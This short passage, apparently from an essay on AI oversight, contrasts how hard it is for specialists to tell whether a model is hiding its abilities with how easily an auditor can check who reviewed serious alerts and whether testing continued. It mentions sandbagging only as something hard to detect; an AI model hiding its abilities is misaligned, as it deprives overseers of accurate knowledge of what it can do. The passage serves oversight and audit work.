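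Some questions take less skill and access to answer than others. A specialist may take months to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities and still get it wrong, but an ordinary security auditor can ask for every serious alert from the past six months and find out who saw it, what they decided and whether the test continued.
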